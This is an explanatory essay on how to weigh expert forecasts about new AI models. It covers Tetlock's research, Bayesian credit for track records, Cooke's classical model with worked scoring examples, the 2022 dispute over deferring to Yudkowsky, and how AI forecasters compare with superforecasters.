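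Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, but not on their qualifications, political views or access to secret information. The experts he called "hedgehogs" explained most things with one theory, often described events as certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified what they said, did modestly better than chance. Detailed knowledge made hedgehogs' long-range predictions worse, because they used it to justify more extreme views.

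Begley reports in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that more famous experts also tended to be less accurate. Tetlock's explanation is that journalists prefer hedgehogs because they give clear, quotable answers. The experts reporters call on release day are therefore probably less accurate than those they don't call.

Tetlock also found that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, even though their predictions were worse on average. His example is Winston Churchill, who was right about Nazi Germany very early but was just as sure, wrongly, that India should not govern itself. The history of scaling fits this pattern. Several of the best forecasts of 2020 and 2021 came from people who took one idea much further than others would. That is a reason to listen to their next idea, but not to assume it is right.

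Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against AI on his exams, objected in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock had deliberately asked difficult and controversial questions, so the results don't show that experts are wrong about the basics of their subjects. The objection is fair, but most judgements made when a model is released are about questions of that kind too.

The economist John Cochrane also defended hedgehogs, arguing that they do best at conditional forecasts, such as what a large stimulus would do to GDP. Robin Hanson replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) that we can score these too by waiting to see which conditions come true, though this takes more forecasts. He doubted that prominent experts would volunteer for such tests, since Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity.

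### What eight correct claims out of ten are worth

An expert who picks the right answer from thousands of possibilities, as a doctor does in choosing a medicine that works, probably wasn't just lucky. But when a new model is released, experts often judge only whether models will do something, and someone tossing a coin would get about half of those judgements right.

Suppose a skilled expert is right about 75% of such claims and a guesser about 50%. Someone makes ten independent claims and gets eight right. The probability of that particular run of hits and misses is 0.75⁸ × 0.25², or about 0.0063, for the skilled expert and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, for the guesser. The run is therefore about 6.4 times as likely to come from a skilled expert as from a guesser. If one commentator in five is skilled, the chance that this one is skilled rises from 20% to about 62%.

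If all ten claims follow from one thesis, such as that scaling will keep working, they will mostly come true or fail together, so the commentator has made little more than one correct judgement. The ratio falls towards 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5 to 1, and the chance that the commentator is skilled rises only from 20% to 27%. If the ten claims rest on three theses, two of which are right, the ratio is 1.1 to 1.

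Gwern Branwen's forecast that larger models would keep improving was very good, but later benchmark records that fit it are not new successes for him. Marcus has correctly predicted year after year that models will go on inventing facts, but those predictions aren't independent of each other, and neither are a sceptic's misses on several benchmarks.

Experts known for one thesis can earn more credit for claims that don't follow from it. For example, Marcus's remark about checkable answers doesn't follow from his view that deep learning was near its limits. Similarly, someone could believe in scaling without expecting chatbots to write "notes to self", as Daniel Kokotajlo predicted they would.

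The 6-to-1 ratio also assumes that you chose the person before seeing the results. A guesser has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right out of ten, so among 100 guessers about five will probably have a record that good, and they are the ones who get interviewed.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to turn experts' records into weights. Analysts have used this "classical model" to assess nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. The analyst first asks the experts "seed questions" from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the answer has a 5% chance of exceeding.

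These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for how far an expert's results depart from this:

mismatch = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, p is the share of answers that an interval should contain, and s is the share it does contain. The sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better.

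The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Two invented experts each forecast ten benchmark scores. For simplicity, each gives the same range every time, and the background range is 0–100%.

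| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range given (middle value 50%) | 30–70% | 40–60% |
| Results below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0006 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.0007 |

The overconfident expert's ranges are half as wide as the cautious expert's, which doubles the information score, but half the results fell above them. The cautious expert therefore gets more than 500 times as much weight. Calibration usually determines which expert gets more weight because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, while information scores vary much less.

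### Do the weights work?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard test of calibration. To see whether weighting experts by performance worked on new questions, the researchers calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel did better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but its forecasts were considerably more informative.

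They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to test whether the differences between experts were just luck. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

In one of their comparisons, asking the experts how unsure they were reduced error more than weighting them by past performance did. If averaging the experts' best guesses gives a typical error of 100, pooling their full ranges with equal weights gives about 68, and weighting those ranges by past performance gives about 61.

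Cooke invented the method, and other researchers have rated it less highly. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes an early test by Robert Clemen in which the weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Cooke replied that these tests removed one seed question at a time, which shifts weight towards experts who got that question wrong and so makes the method look worse. In Colson and Cooke's own test, the weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. But nearly all this evidence concerns other seed questions, because the questions analysts care about are seldom answered.

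AI would be a good field for a proper test because many forecasts can be checked within a year. An organiser could ask the experts who comment on new models for ranges on next year's benchmark scores, calculate each expert's weight when the results come in, and apply those weights to the same experts' views on questions that take longer to answer.

An expert's record is hard to weigh mainly because benchmark scores tend to rise together. Calleo estimated that, because of similar correlations, the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

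A shared surprise also makes everyone look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. An organiser who tested experts only on mathematics and coding benchmarks in 2025 might have given nearly all the weight to whoever was most optimistic. Mixing those benchmarks with questions about revenue, robots, false-alarm rates and public opinion would be better.

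The number of seed questions matters too. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the panel got 85.9% right, slightly less than a panel weighted by a rival scheme. With 50, it got 87.4% right and did better than the rival.

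### Does a good record carry over to other subjects?

The people who predicted capabilities best have done worse on politics and culture. Kokotajlo has said he was probably wrong to expect AI to change people's political views. Nardo argues that this weakness matters more now, because the future of AI increasingly depends on questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and whether job losses will cause a political backlash.

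Some habits may carry over between subjects, so a person who gives ranges that are too narrow for benchmarks may well do the same for employment. But Cooke's evidence that differences between experts persist comes from questions within one field, which the experts answered in one sitting. *Evaluating expertise* suggests looking at how experts reach their conclusions as well as how often they are right, because their method shows how far their skill is likely to extend. Someone who forecasts well by extending trends should do well where there is a steady trend to extend. A good record on benchmarks therefore deserves considerable weight in forecasts of next year's benchmarks, a little in forecasts of economic effects, and hardly any on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which nobody has a record of predicting.

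### Should a bad record count against a good argument?

An expert's record hardly matters when you can check the argument yourself. Alex Lawsen wrote his reply to Apple's paper partly as a joke, but anyone with patience could confirm his claim that some of the paper's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A record is useful when you can't check the argument. For example, LeCun's calculation about compounding errors is easy to follow, but it assumes that a model's errors are independent, and a layperson can't easily tell whether they are.

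In such cases, Goldman suggests watching how the two experts respond to each other's points. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick and fluent answers may only show practice at debating.

Dismissing experts for past errors can also mean missing what they get right. Anyone who stopped reading Marcus after 2022 because he was wrong about deep learning hitting a wall would not have seen his correct warnings about invented facts. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, though not at forecasting. It therefore makes sense to use experts' records to decide how far to trust their confidence, but still to read arguments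 from some whose forecasts have failed.

### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

This distinction was central to an argument in 2022 about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. Many people who were worried about AI gave his estimates a lot of weight because he had thought about the subject for so long and developed many of the original arguments.

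Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that they should be more careful. He gave examples from Yudkowsky's record:

- He had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction.
- He had thought his own team could build AGI before 2010.
- He had been confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap, in one place, without needing much computing power.

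Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention but that his confidence did not deserve unusual weight.

Some readers answered that deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that he had been early with important ones. Readers also disagreed about whether to give an overconfident expert less weight than a more cautious one or to correct the expert's numbers. If someone's 95% predictions have come true 60% of the time, for example, you can read the next one as 60%. Correcting the numbers keeps the expert's information, but estimating the correction takes dozens of comparable predictions, and Yudkowsky has made few that anyone can grade. Garfinkel later wrote, in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer or defended it more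 explicitly.

Events since then have supported both sides. Yudkowsky won his bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and Scott Aaronson's reassessment favoured him. But contrary to his expectations, progress has required enormous computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another. None of this tests his claim about extinction, so Garfinkel's conclusion still seems right. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but it can't justify near-certainty about an event unlike any he has predicted before.

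### Could AI forecasters do the job instead?

In 2026 AI systems reached the level of the best human forecasters on standard questions about politics, economics and current events. On the benchmark ForecastBench, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect, since you would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

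One system, from Cassi AI, has also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual, one-off events. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024. Humans and machines answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty.

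Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that human and AI superforecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before the end of the year. AI did solve one in that time, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the 1.0 for a forecast of 0%.

It is also unclear how well AI systems handle conditional questions, such as how a ban on releasing a certain kind of model would affect the number of cyberattacks. In tests about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that they can forecast the causal effects of a decision in the real world. An auditor also cannot safely use a current model to judge how plausible a 2020 statement was at the time, because the model's training data probably includes what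 happened next.

An AI forecast could still be useful as a baseline. If someone saved one on the day of each major release, auditors could later compare experts' forecasts with it on the same questions. This would help show whether an expert's good record came from skill or from easy questions.

### Reading a statement about a new release

An expert's statement usually combines several claims, and the best person to trust on one may be a poor guide to another.

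| Claim | Whose word counts most | What to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model did this task | People who ran it, including company staff | The prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and the failures |
| It does the task reliably | Outside testers, and people who have to use the results | The success rate and the false-alarm rate on tasks chosen beforehand |
| Later models will, or never will, do it | Forecasters who extend measured trends and publish their misses | A probability, a date and a test |
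| It will transform the economy or politics | People with a record in that field, though few are good at this | The measure they have in mind and how their last such forecast turned out |
| It does, or doesn't, really understand | Nobody's record helps | An observation that would change the speaker's mind |

It helps to ask a well-known sceptic or enthusiast a question whose answer doesn't follow from their main thesis. LeCun could say which office tasks models will handle in a year, and Amodei could say which they won't. Their answers would be more informative than another statement for or against scaling.

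Writing down your own probability before you read what anyone else thinks is also worthwhile. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from having to think the question through. A written forecast also gives you a record to compare with the experts' when the next model comes out.
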